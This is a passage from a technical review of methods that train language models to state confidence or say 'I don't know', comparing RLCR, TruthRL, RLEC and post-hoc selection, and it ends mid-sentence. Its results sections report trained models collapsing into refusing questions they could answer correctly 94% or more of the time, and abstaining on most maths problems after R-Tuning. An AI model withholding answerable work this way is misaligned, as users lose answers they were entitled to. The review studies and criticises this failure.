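Some reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network that can supply a confidence score. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a second network, the critic, predicts a response's reward from the text so far. PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. Training minimises the squared error of the critic's predictions. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the prediction estimates the probability that the answer will be correct, and the squared error is the Brier score.

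Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the end of each response as the confidence score. On BeyondAIME, its calibration error was 0.06, much lower than that of any of their models' stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.88. On SimpleQA, it still tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.73, but its calibration error was 0.67. The method needs no calibration reward or extra text, but it requires keeping the critic and running it alongside the model, and users of commercial models have no access to a critic.

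A single score for a long solution doesn't show which part is doubtful. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models to state a confidence for each step of a final solution, so that software could highlight the steps below the user's threshold. Replacing those steps with "I don't know" would often make the rest of the solution unintelligible, because later steps depend on them.

The training data marked only the final answer as right or wrong, so the researchers had to combine the step scores into one confidence before applying the reward. Multiplying the scores can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, which may be reasonable for a wrong solution even though 80% is too high for most of its steps. If the combined confidence is the lowest score instead, the model has to score at least one step at about 11% to express the same doubt.

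With GPT-5 judging whether each step was right, the untrained model's step scores had an AUROC of 0.62. Training with the product of the step scores raised it to 0.74, and training with the lowest step score raised it to 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's step scores were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.13 against 0.26, mainly because 89% of its steps were right and it was confident in nearly all of them. Encouragingly, training on final answers alone helped locate bad steps, though this test relied on GPT-5's judgement for its labels.

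The critic was no use for this purpose. Its prediction fell when the model ran into a contradiction, often well after the step that caused the contradiction. The critic estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, given the work so far, so an unnoticed mistake doesn't lower its estimate.

### Better calibration without better ranking

In several of these experiments, training improved calibration far more than ranking. The clearest case is Gemma 4 E2B on the altered HotpotQA, where Tan and colleagues found that RLCR cut the untrained model's calibration error from 0.46 to 0.07, while AUROC went from 0.74 to 0.73. Damani and colleagues got similar results on HotpotQA with OLMo 2 7B, another open model. Its calibration error was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. Its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than it would have got by stating its average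 accuracy as its confidence every time.

The size of the rewards may help explain this. If a model is right 62% of the time and always claims 100% confidence, switching to a constant 62% raises its average RLCR reward by 0.14. If it then learned that half its answers have an 80% chance of being right and the other half 44%, stating those figures would add only another 0.03. Learning the average is easier and raises the reward more, but abstention becomes useful when the model takes the harder step of telling its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

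A higher AUROC after training doesn't always mean a better model either. In the Gemma experiment, the doubled Brier term gave the highest AUROC of any reward with a correctness bonus, 0.90, but accuracy was 30%, compared with 42% for RLCR. When a model gives up on a question and states a confidence near 0, its wrong answer is very easy to rank below correct ones. Comparing rewards therefore requires checking accuracy as well as AUROC.

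Ranking answers to different questions is a separate task from choosing among several answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question twice, once rightly and once wrongly, and states 50% confidence both times. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between the two answers. In practice, stated confidence helps somewhat with this choice. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

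### Rewarding the ranking itself

If the aim is to decide which answers to withhold, a developer could reward a model directly for ranking its answers well. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with RLSR, a method based on the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC depends on the order of all the answers, so an answer can't be scored on its own. RLSR therefore pools the responses to several questions, sorts them by stated confidence and gives each a weight that depends on its position. The weight is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong.

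With ten responses, the most confident has a weight of 2.93, the next 1.93 and the least confident 0.10. AURC gives errors these same weights, but it gives right answers no weight, however confident they are. Luo and colleagues added a reward for right answers so that training would also raise confidence in them and widen the confidence gap between right and wrong answers.

They report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than with either RLVR or RLCR, both on tasks like those in training and on new ones. This fits the evidence that RLCR often does little to improve ranking.

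In principle, however, the reward favors a higher position for any answer that is more likely right than wrong, even at the expense of a better answer. This is because an answer with weight *w* and probability *q* of being right has an expected reward of *w*(2*q* − 1). If training followed this incentive fully, answers with a 60% chance of being right and answers with a 95% chance would both end up at the top of the scale, and a user with a 90% threshold could not tell them apart.

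RLSR is also not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out, so nothing in it keeps the stated numbers calibrated. A developer who used it would need a set of marked answers to find which stated number corresponds to the required accuracy. RLCR's stated number is meant to serve directly as the threshold, but results on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA suggest that it also needs checking against marked answers whenever the questions change.

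## Training a model to say "I don't know"

A model that states its confidence still answers every question, and someone else has to decide which answers to use. Abstention training teaches the model to make that decision itself by writing "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels

*R-Tuning* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to say "I don't know". The developer finds questions that the model can't answer, then trains it to express uncertainty on those and to answer the rest. One variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answers to unknown questions with explicit refusals. Models with 3 to 13 billion parameters trained this way refused a very high share of questions that have no answer, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused few of them.

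Developers sample a model's responses to find the questions it can't answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They drew 256 responses to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was right. This is a very low standard for knowing an answer. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries, so it would usually be trained to answer that question.

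The labels also become outdated, because they describe the model before training, and training changes what it can answer. Wei and colleagues tested the same labels in their reinforcement learning method, giving the model a point for abstaining on questions marked as unknown. Its average net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) fell from 25.6 to 23.2 across four tests. They attribute the fall to the labels becoming outdated.

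Fine-tuning on refusals can also make a model abstain far too often on unfamiliar material. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model got 83% right. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it abstained on 91% and got 2% right. The fine-tuning had also damaged the model's maths, so excess caution explains only part of the drop. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the bare answers to the same factual questions, with no "I don't know" labels, it got only 16% of the problems right.

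### Rewards with three values

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels marking which questions the model can't answer. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. It uses GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question. Abstentions score above average and become more likely if all the attempted answers in the group are wrong, but score below average and become less likely if all of them are right. Because the model generates new responses throughout training, the comparison reflects what it can currently answer.

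A reward that gives −1 to both errors and abstentions can't teach a model to abstain. If a group of responses contains only errors and abstentions, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. If the group also includes a right answer, the abstentions score lower than it does, so training discourages them. In the experiments, this reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero.

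The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 44% | 8% | 53% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 51% | 49% | 0% | 51% | 1 |
| R-Tuning | 48% | 33% | 19% | 59% | 15 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 21 |
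| TruthRL | 57% | 19% | 24% | 74% | 37 |

A model trained with TruthRL gives somewhat fewer right answers than one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and about half as many wrong ones. It also gives more right answers than the original model, so part of the gain comes from better answering and not only from choosing when to abstain. The next section separates the two. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other trained models were wrong on nearly all of them. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, which is slightly worse than abstaining on everything if each wrong answer cancels a right one.

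Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, and concluded that 0 works best. But their net score also gives abstentions 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. With a reward of 0.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A net score with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers sets the same threshold. On that score, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would get about 3 and the one trained with 0 about −2.

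### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer, and they train a separate model for each value of *L*. They first trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which of five to seven islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

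With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and was right 84% of the time. Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the puzzles a model chose to answer, rose to 95% at a penalty of 1, 97% at 2 and over 99% at 10. The models abstained mostly on the harder puzzles. Training nearly failed at a penalty of 10, where abstention on the easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 before falling to 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and never recovered.

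They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5 4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 leads to 25 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer errors per 100 problems. Assuming both models could solve the same problems, the extra answers withheld would have been right about 88% of the time. Withholding them is roughly correct under a penalty of 10, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91%.

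Each model tended to do best at the penalty it was trained on, although on MATH this held for only three of the five penalties. A company using this method would have to train and store a separate model for each level of risk it wanted to offer.

### Collapse into always or never answering

The model that abstains on everything is an example of the main failure of these rewards. Training can leave a model stuck answering nearly every question or nearly none, even when answering only some would get a higher reward.

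In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Qwen3 8B, which is strong at maths, abstained on almost no maths problems during training. Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker, ended up abstaining on all of them when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more. Before training, it could solve 46% of the problems in the MATH500 maths test, so there were many problems it should still have tried.

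They trace both failures to GRPO's comparison with the group average. If abstaining earns *r*, an abstention scores below average exactly when

*P*ᵣ/(*P*ᵣ + *P*_w) > *r*,

where *P*ᵣ and *P*_w are the shares of right and wrong answers in the group. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a bias against justified caution. But the left side is the model's accuracy on that question when it answers, so the condition is just the threshold rule. On any single question, the pressure has the right direction. The trouble must come from how the pressures on different questions combine.

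*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses that combination. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering half of the training questions correctly and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5 points. Answering earns 0.45 points on average for an easy question and −3.4 for a hard one. A model that hasn't yet learned to tell them apart will mostly learn to answer less often, on easy questions as well as hard ones, because the push from the hard questions is over seven times as strong.

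The model could in principle learn the difference later, but by then it has almost stopped learning. If it answers with probability *p*, the effect of the reward on that decision is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.0001. Developers often add a KL penalty to pull a model back when it drifts too far from its starting point, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull on this decision shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show steady improvement.

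Researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on trivia questions, where it had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. On 500 questions that it could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast, kept refusing for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering many of the questions again.

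Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, which their theory requires for a collapse. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data probably didn't meet this condition. But without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 7B got only 35% of CRAG right when trained to answer everything, which loses points if each wrong answer is penalized by 1. After TruthRL training, it still answered a third of the questions. If the training questions were about as hard as the test ones, the condition was met without a collapse, so it makes a collapse possible but not certain. Che and colleagues haven't tested models that can refuse in their own words at any point in the response, as TruthRL's can.

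Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence, much as in RLCR, and to apply the threshold afterwards. On the same mixture, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and also improved accuracy. However, the confidence came from a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence would work as well.

Other remedies still let the model choose when to abstain. UCPO compares right answers only with wrong ones, and sets the bonus for abstaining separately. The bonus grows when errors are common and shrinks as the model abstains more or becomes more accurate. This avoided both extremes, but coverage still fell considerably. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B trained with ordinary GRPO got 71% right and 29% wrong. With UCPO, its published scores work out to about 60% right, 14% wrong and 26% abstentions. Because the bonus keeps changing, it doesn't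 correspond to any fixed threshold that a user could choose.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change what the training maximises. Their first experiment used a small network that had to find its way through a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. With a reward of 0.4 for retreating, two standard algorithms soon retreated every time. At 0.1, one of them almost stopped retreating. Their own method, GracefulRL, maximises

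(1 − *c*) ln P(success) + *c* ln(1 − P(error)),

where *c* between 0 and 1 sets the caution. The logarithms keep the training signal alive, because raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

The logarithms also change the ideal behaviour. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, this objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*), or always if that is more than 1. The model should always answer when *q* is at least *c*, as under the threshold rule, but it should also sometimes answer when *q* is lower. For example, if *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, it should answer 40% of the time.

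On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79% of problems to 9%, while its right answers fell by only three percentage points. At most two thirds of the answers it still gave were therefore right.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Developers wouldn't need a separate model for each error penalty if one model could follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model with a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a random threshold *t* between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the error penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*).

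After training on many thresholds at once, Qwen3 4B still abstained about equally often at every threshold on AIME problems. Even at a threshold of 0, where abstaining is pointless, it abstained enough to perform worse than a model trained only for correctness. The researchers attributed this failure to noise from training on so many thresholds together.

Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH, where each prompt stated one of five penalties. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the one given the penalty in its prompt.

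*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces Wu and colleagues' failure more specifically to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight responses with six right and two wrong, a penalty of *L* for each wrong answer gives an average reward of (6 − 2*L*)/8 and a standard deviation of 0.433(1 + *L*). A right answer is 0.25(1 + *L*) above the average and a wrong one 0.75(1 + *L*) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + *L*, so right answers get +0.58 and wrong ones −1.73 at every penalty, even though the threshold in the prompt changes.

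The same cancellation happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Only a group with all three carries information about the threshold. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the abstentions score below average at a penalty of 1 and above average at a penalty of 9. Both results are correct, because the model's answers were right two thirds of the time. But such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

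Che and colleagues found a related effect in models that have nearly stopped answering. If a group contains a single answer among abstentions, GRPO gives that answer a positive score if it is right and an equally large negative score if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty that should make it answer only above 82%.

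RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, makes three changes. One is that it subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so a wrong answer in the example gets −1.5 at a penalty of 1 and −7.5 at a penalty of 9.

The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − *t*)ᵇ. With *b* = 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, so no reward is larger than 1 in magnitude. The threshold stays the same because all three rewards for a given target shrink by the same factor.

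The third change is a schedule that raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With *b* fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With *b* fixed at 1, it never learned to distinguish them.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions, with targets from 0 to 90%, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with TruthRL's reward or Explicit Risk Thresholding.

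He and colleagues describe this as the first successful training of a single language model to follow explicit confidence targets. GracefulRL's maths model comes close. It responds to five levels of caution, but the prompt expresses them in phrases such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" rather than numbers. The division in GRPO may not explain every earlier failure. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without the division for their logic puzzles, and if they also used that version on MATH, their model's weak response must have another cause.

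### Did the answers reach the promised accuracy?

The prompt tells RLEC's model to answer only if its confidence is at least as high as the target, so a user who sets a 90% target would expect at least 90% of the answers to be right. At that target, 81% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were right. Most of the lower targets were too easy to be informative, since a model whose answers are right 68% of the time already meets every target up to 60%.

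The misses were far larger on some subjects. He and colleagues report the average shortfall in accuracy over ten targets from 0 to 90%, counting the shortfall as zero when accuracy exceeded the target. The average was zero on GSM8K and MATH-500, 26 percentage points on AA-Omniscience, and 38 points on SimpleQA's factual questions. The SimpleQA figure implies that fewer than a tenth of the model's answers were right.

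A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did better overall. Its average shortfall was only 0.1 points across all the questions pooled together, but 37 points on SimpleQA and 21 on AA-Omniscience. The pooled figure is low because most of the questions came from tests on which the model does well. Someone who asks only about obscure facts would get much lower accuracy than they requested.

At 4 billion parameters, RLEC's pooled shortfall was 1.3 points and RLCR's was 9.0, but RLCR's figure probably reflects too much caution at the 90% target. The measure assigns zero accuracy to a model that gives no answers at a target, so a model that missed only the 90% target in this way would have a shortfall of exactly 9.0. RLCR also has that figure on four of the eight individual tests. On a score that also rewards right answers, RLCR did better than RLEC at this size but worse at 30 billion.

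RLEC does offer finer control. RLCR's stated confidence came only in steps of ten percentage points, while RLEC's abstention rate on AIME problems rose fairly smoothly as the target increased one point at a time. As abstention rose, wrong answers declined much faster than right ones.

### When the prompt includes documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. A model may then need to abstain because the passages don't contain the answer, or because it can't tell which passage to believe. Training doesn't change whether a passage contains the answer, so labels for missing evidence stay correct as the model learns, unlike labels for missing knowledge. *GRACE* (2026) takes advantage of this by training on questions that come with supporting passages, distracting passages and a record of the exact sentences needed for the answer. A program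 can then check a response against the evidence as well as the final answer.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges only the answer but adjusts the three rewards. The penalty for a wrong answer is up to half a point larger when its token probabilities are high than when they are low. The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses to the same question. It is about +0.39 if one of them was right and four were wrong, and −0.39 if four were right and one was wrong.

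CalibraRL and TruthRL were compared on three sets of questions, with each model given the same five Wikipedia passages per question. With Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL raised average selective accuracy from 65% to 69%, but the model answered about 50% of the questions instead of 62%. Per 100 questions, it gave six fewer right answers and six fewer wrong ones, so the net score stayed at 22. The gain was clearer with Qwen2.5 7B, where right answers rose from 38 to 40 per 100, wrong ones fell from 23 to 19, and the net score rose from 15 to 21.

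### Explaining what is missing, or stopping partway

An "I don't know" is more useful when it tells the user what to do next. If a question gives a train's speed and asks how far it travelled, a useful response would point out that the journey time is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and explain what is missing when a question is clear but lacks the information needed to answer it. The reward covers both the decision to abstain and whether the explanation is correct. Training improved abstention and explanations on unanswerable questions and largely preserved performance on answerable ones.

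A model that acts step by step can abstain by stopping with part of the job done. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares and loses by hitting a mine. When the model earned nothing for an unfinished board, it cleared 67% of the boards and hit a mine on 17%, mostly late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward. When it earned half a point for running out of turns without hitting a mine, it cleared 77% and hit a mine on 6%. A model trained using a standard algorithm with the same half point collapsed and never cleared a board.

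### Does the training make models less useful?

Critics of abstention training worry that models will decline questions they could have answered, and nearly all of these methods do lose some right answers. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many errors the training prevents. The table shows right answers lost and errors prevented per 100 questions. The last column divides right answers lost by errors prevented, and the training is worthwhile when the error penalty is above that ratio.

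| Change | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Worthwhile above a penalty of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GracefulRL, least to most cautious (AIME) | 3 | 70 | 0.04 |
| Right-or-wrong reward to TruthRL (CRAG) | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 0 to 1 (MATH) | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO to UCPO (MMLU) | 11 | 15 | 0.75 |
| TruthRL to CalibraRL (Llama 3 8B) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, penalty 1 to 10 (MATH) | 25 | 3.5 | 7 |
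| Original model to R-Tuning (GSM8K) | 81 | 10 | 8 |

The criticism is weak for the first three changes, since even a user who minds an error only a fifth as much as they value a right answer would roughly break even or gain. Later changes lose more right answers for each error they avoid, and the move to a penalty of 10 would suit only a user who considers an error at least seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

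The charge is strongest where a model withholds answers that would, on average, earn it more reward than abstaining. The clearest case is the collapsed model of Che and colleagues, which stopped answering questions that it got right at least 94% of the time. Milder cases may be common. Mohamadi and colleagues gave their penalty-1 model the same puzzles up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer. Its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About 79% of the additional answers were right, far above the 50% threshold. A single forced attempt might have done worse, since repeated asking continues until the model chooses to answer.

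Models trained with a fixed penalty also give users no easy way to ask for a guess. With RLEC, users can do this by setting the target to 0. At that setting, its 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% of the test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be correct.

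## Setting the threshold outside the model, and escalating

Selective answering keeps the decision to answer outside the model, whereas abstention training builds it in. The model answers every question, a separate score estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and a program withholds the answers that score below a threshold. Moving the threshold changes how often the system answers without retraining the model, so one model can serve users with very different tolerance for errors.

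### Answering better or withholding better

At a fixed coverage, a lower error rate comes from better answers or from better choices about which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues express this as an exact formula that compares a system with the model it started from:

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − *G*_dis · (1 − *c*)/*c*

*c* is coverage, not confidence, *r* is the share of released answers that are wrong, and *r*₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*ₐₙₛ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

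Suppose a starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and withholds 30, including 25 that it originally got wrong. Among the 70, it corrects five wrong answers and changes two right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 40 − 25 − 5 + 2 = 12 errors, or 17% of the 70 answers.

TruthRL trains a model by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones but not abstentions. Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare it with selective answering on the same model without that training, at the same coverage. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions (PopQA, TriviaQA, and Natural Questions, which is drawn from Google searches). The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

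| | Withheld questions the starting model got wrong | Gain from better answering |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 59.5% | none |
| P(True) | 74.8% | none |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | none |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL looks much better than token probabilities at choosing which answers to withhold, but token probabilities are a very weak baseline. The published figures imply that the starting models got about 55% of the questions wrong on average, so withholding at random would have scored about 55%. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated samples, matched TruthRL on average and beat it in six of the nine combinations.

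TruthRL still had the lower error rate because it answered better. With Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, for example, 40.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 46.3% for selective answering with semantic entropy. Better answering lowered TruthRL's error rate by 6.5 points, while slightly worse withholding raised it by 0.7 points.

The formula counts an abstention as correct if the starting model got the question wrong, even if the trained model has since learned the answer. TruthRL may therefore withhold some correct answers without lowering its score on this measure.

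### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use an outside score to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select, or TAPS. They trained each model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to its activations to predict which answers were right.

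The table shows average error rates. Within each row, every method answers the same share of questions. The TruthRL row uses its standard reward of 0 for abstaining.

| Abstention training method | Its own error rate | Untrained model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on a model with no additional training. The comparison with TruthRL was closer. Zhang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL using three different rewards for abstaining, which gives 27 comparisons. TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of them, and across all 27 its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only one of the three models built for long reasoning. TAPS won all nine comparisons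 with Qwen3 8B but only eight of the other 18, where its error rate was 0.3 points higher on average. I would call the two methods tied on error rates. TAPS may have an advantage on reasoning models, but that needs testing on more than one.

TAPS clearly gives developers more control over coverage than TruthRL does. Its threshold can produce any coverage, while changing TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate test, raising that reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect. Adding a probe to a TruthRL model sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but the probe can only lower coverage, because it can't recover an answer that the model never gave.

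Training for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama 3.1 8B it often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. Refitting requires marked answers (they had training sets of 5,000 to 10,000 questions), whereas semantic entropy needs none but takes ten extra samples per question.

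Zhang and colleagues haven't tested larger models, questions with retrieved documents, or agents that carry out tasks, so their results don't rule out a benefit from learning to abstain. But the results do mean that a new abstention method should have to beat an accuracy-trained model with a good outside score, not just the model it started from.

### Learning which answers to release

The outside score can also be trained. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3 14B's answers without changing them. They collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the mark from the question and answer alone. They then calibrated the selector's scores on another 500 questions.

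They compared the selector with the original model's P(True) score, calibrated on the same 500 questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Both methods filtered the same answers, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better which ones to withhold. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21% of the 2,000 and was wrong on 11% of those it released.

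The labeled answers alone don't explain the selector's gain. Using the same 8,000 labels to readjust the P(True) score hardly changed the results, because readjusting can't alter the order of the answers. The selector learned a better order, which raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

The selector did not transfer well to Natural Questions. It still beat P(True), but 43% of the answers it released were wrong, so at those thresholds it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The automatic grader makes the result look somewhat worse than it is, because it accepts only answers that match a listed one. A partial human review brought the selector's score closer to zero, but not above it.

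Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. The best version answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions and got 22.1% of those wrong, worse than the selector on both measures. But each run used only 504 questions, about a quarter as many as the selector, and results varied widely between runs. The study is therefore only weak evidence against reinforcement learning, though it is still good evidence for the selector.

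The value of a better confidence score also depends on the threshold. Subramani and colleagues measure this value by giving 1 − *t* points for releasing a right answer and *t* points for withholding a wrong one, then dividing by the points a perfect score would earn. On MMLU, at thresholds above two thirds, six models' own token probabilities earned 0.54 of the maximum on average. A classifier that used activations from the models' late layers earned 0.80, and the best of the other methods earned 0.74. A system can do well on this measure without being useful. If half of a model's answers are right and the threshold is 90%, withholding every answer earns 0.9 of the maximum.

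### Turning a score into a guarantee

Even a score that ranks answers well doesn't show where to put the threshold. Suppose an office will tolerate errors in at most 5% of released answers. It could grade a few hundred answers and pick the lowest threshold that keeps errors within that limit. But some thresholds will meet the limit on this sample by luck, and picking the lowest makes it more likely that the office chooses one of those. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), thresholds set without allowing for chance broke a 15% limit in 61% to 93% of random splits of the data.

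Conformal and risk-control methods allow for chance. They use held-out questions, which played no part in building the score, and assume that future questions will come from the same source. The score itself doesn't have to be calibrated. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple version called CIC:

1. Run the model on the held-out questions, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
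2. For each candidate threshold, count the released answers, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from *n* and *e*.
4. Use the most lenient threshold whose upper bound is within the limit, or report that no threshold qualifies.

The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper bound on the error rate. For 95% confidence, the bound is the rate *u* at which a system would make *e* or fewer errors in *n* answers only 5% of the time. With 6 errors in 300 released answers, the measured error rate is 2%, but the upper bound is about 4%. An office with a 3% limit would have to reject this threshold even though the measured rate is below 3%.

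With no errors, the bound *u* solves (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 released answers without a mistake. With one mistake, it takes 473. If only a tenth of the model's answers clear the threshold, the office would have to mark nearly 3,000 questions to get 299 released answers. Very low limits are therefore hard to certify in specialist fields, where an expert has to do the marking.

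The choice of bound also affects whether a usable threshold exists. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound than Clopper–Pearson. It is the measured error rate plus √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of answers checked and *δ* is the permitted chance of failure, here 5%. For 6 errors in 300, Hoeffding gives about 9% and Clopper–Pearson about 4%. In Dong and Shinnou's tests of Llama 3.1 8B on everyday-knowledge questions, the model was wrong 27% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% limit on the error rate, no threshold was acceptable under the Hoeffding bound in any of 100 random splits. Under Clopper–Pearson, every split had an acceptable threshold, and the system answered 39% of the questions with an average error rate of 4.1%.

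Some limits are out of reach at high coverage whatever the method. If a model is wrong on a share *μ* of all questions and the limit is *α*, the best possible score would withhold only wrong answers, and it would still have to withhold at least

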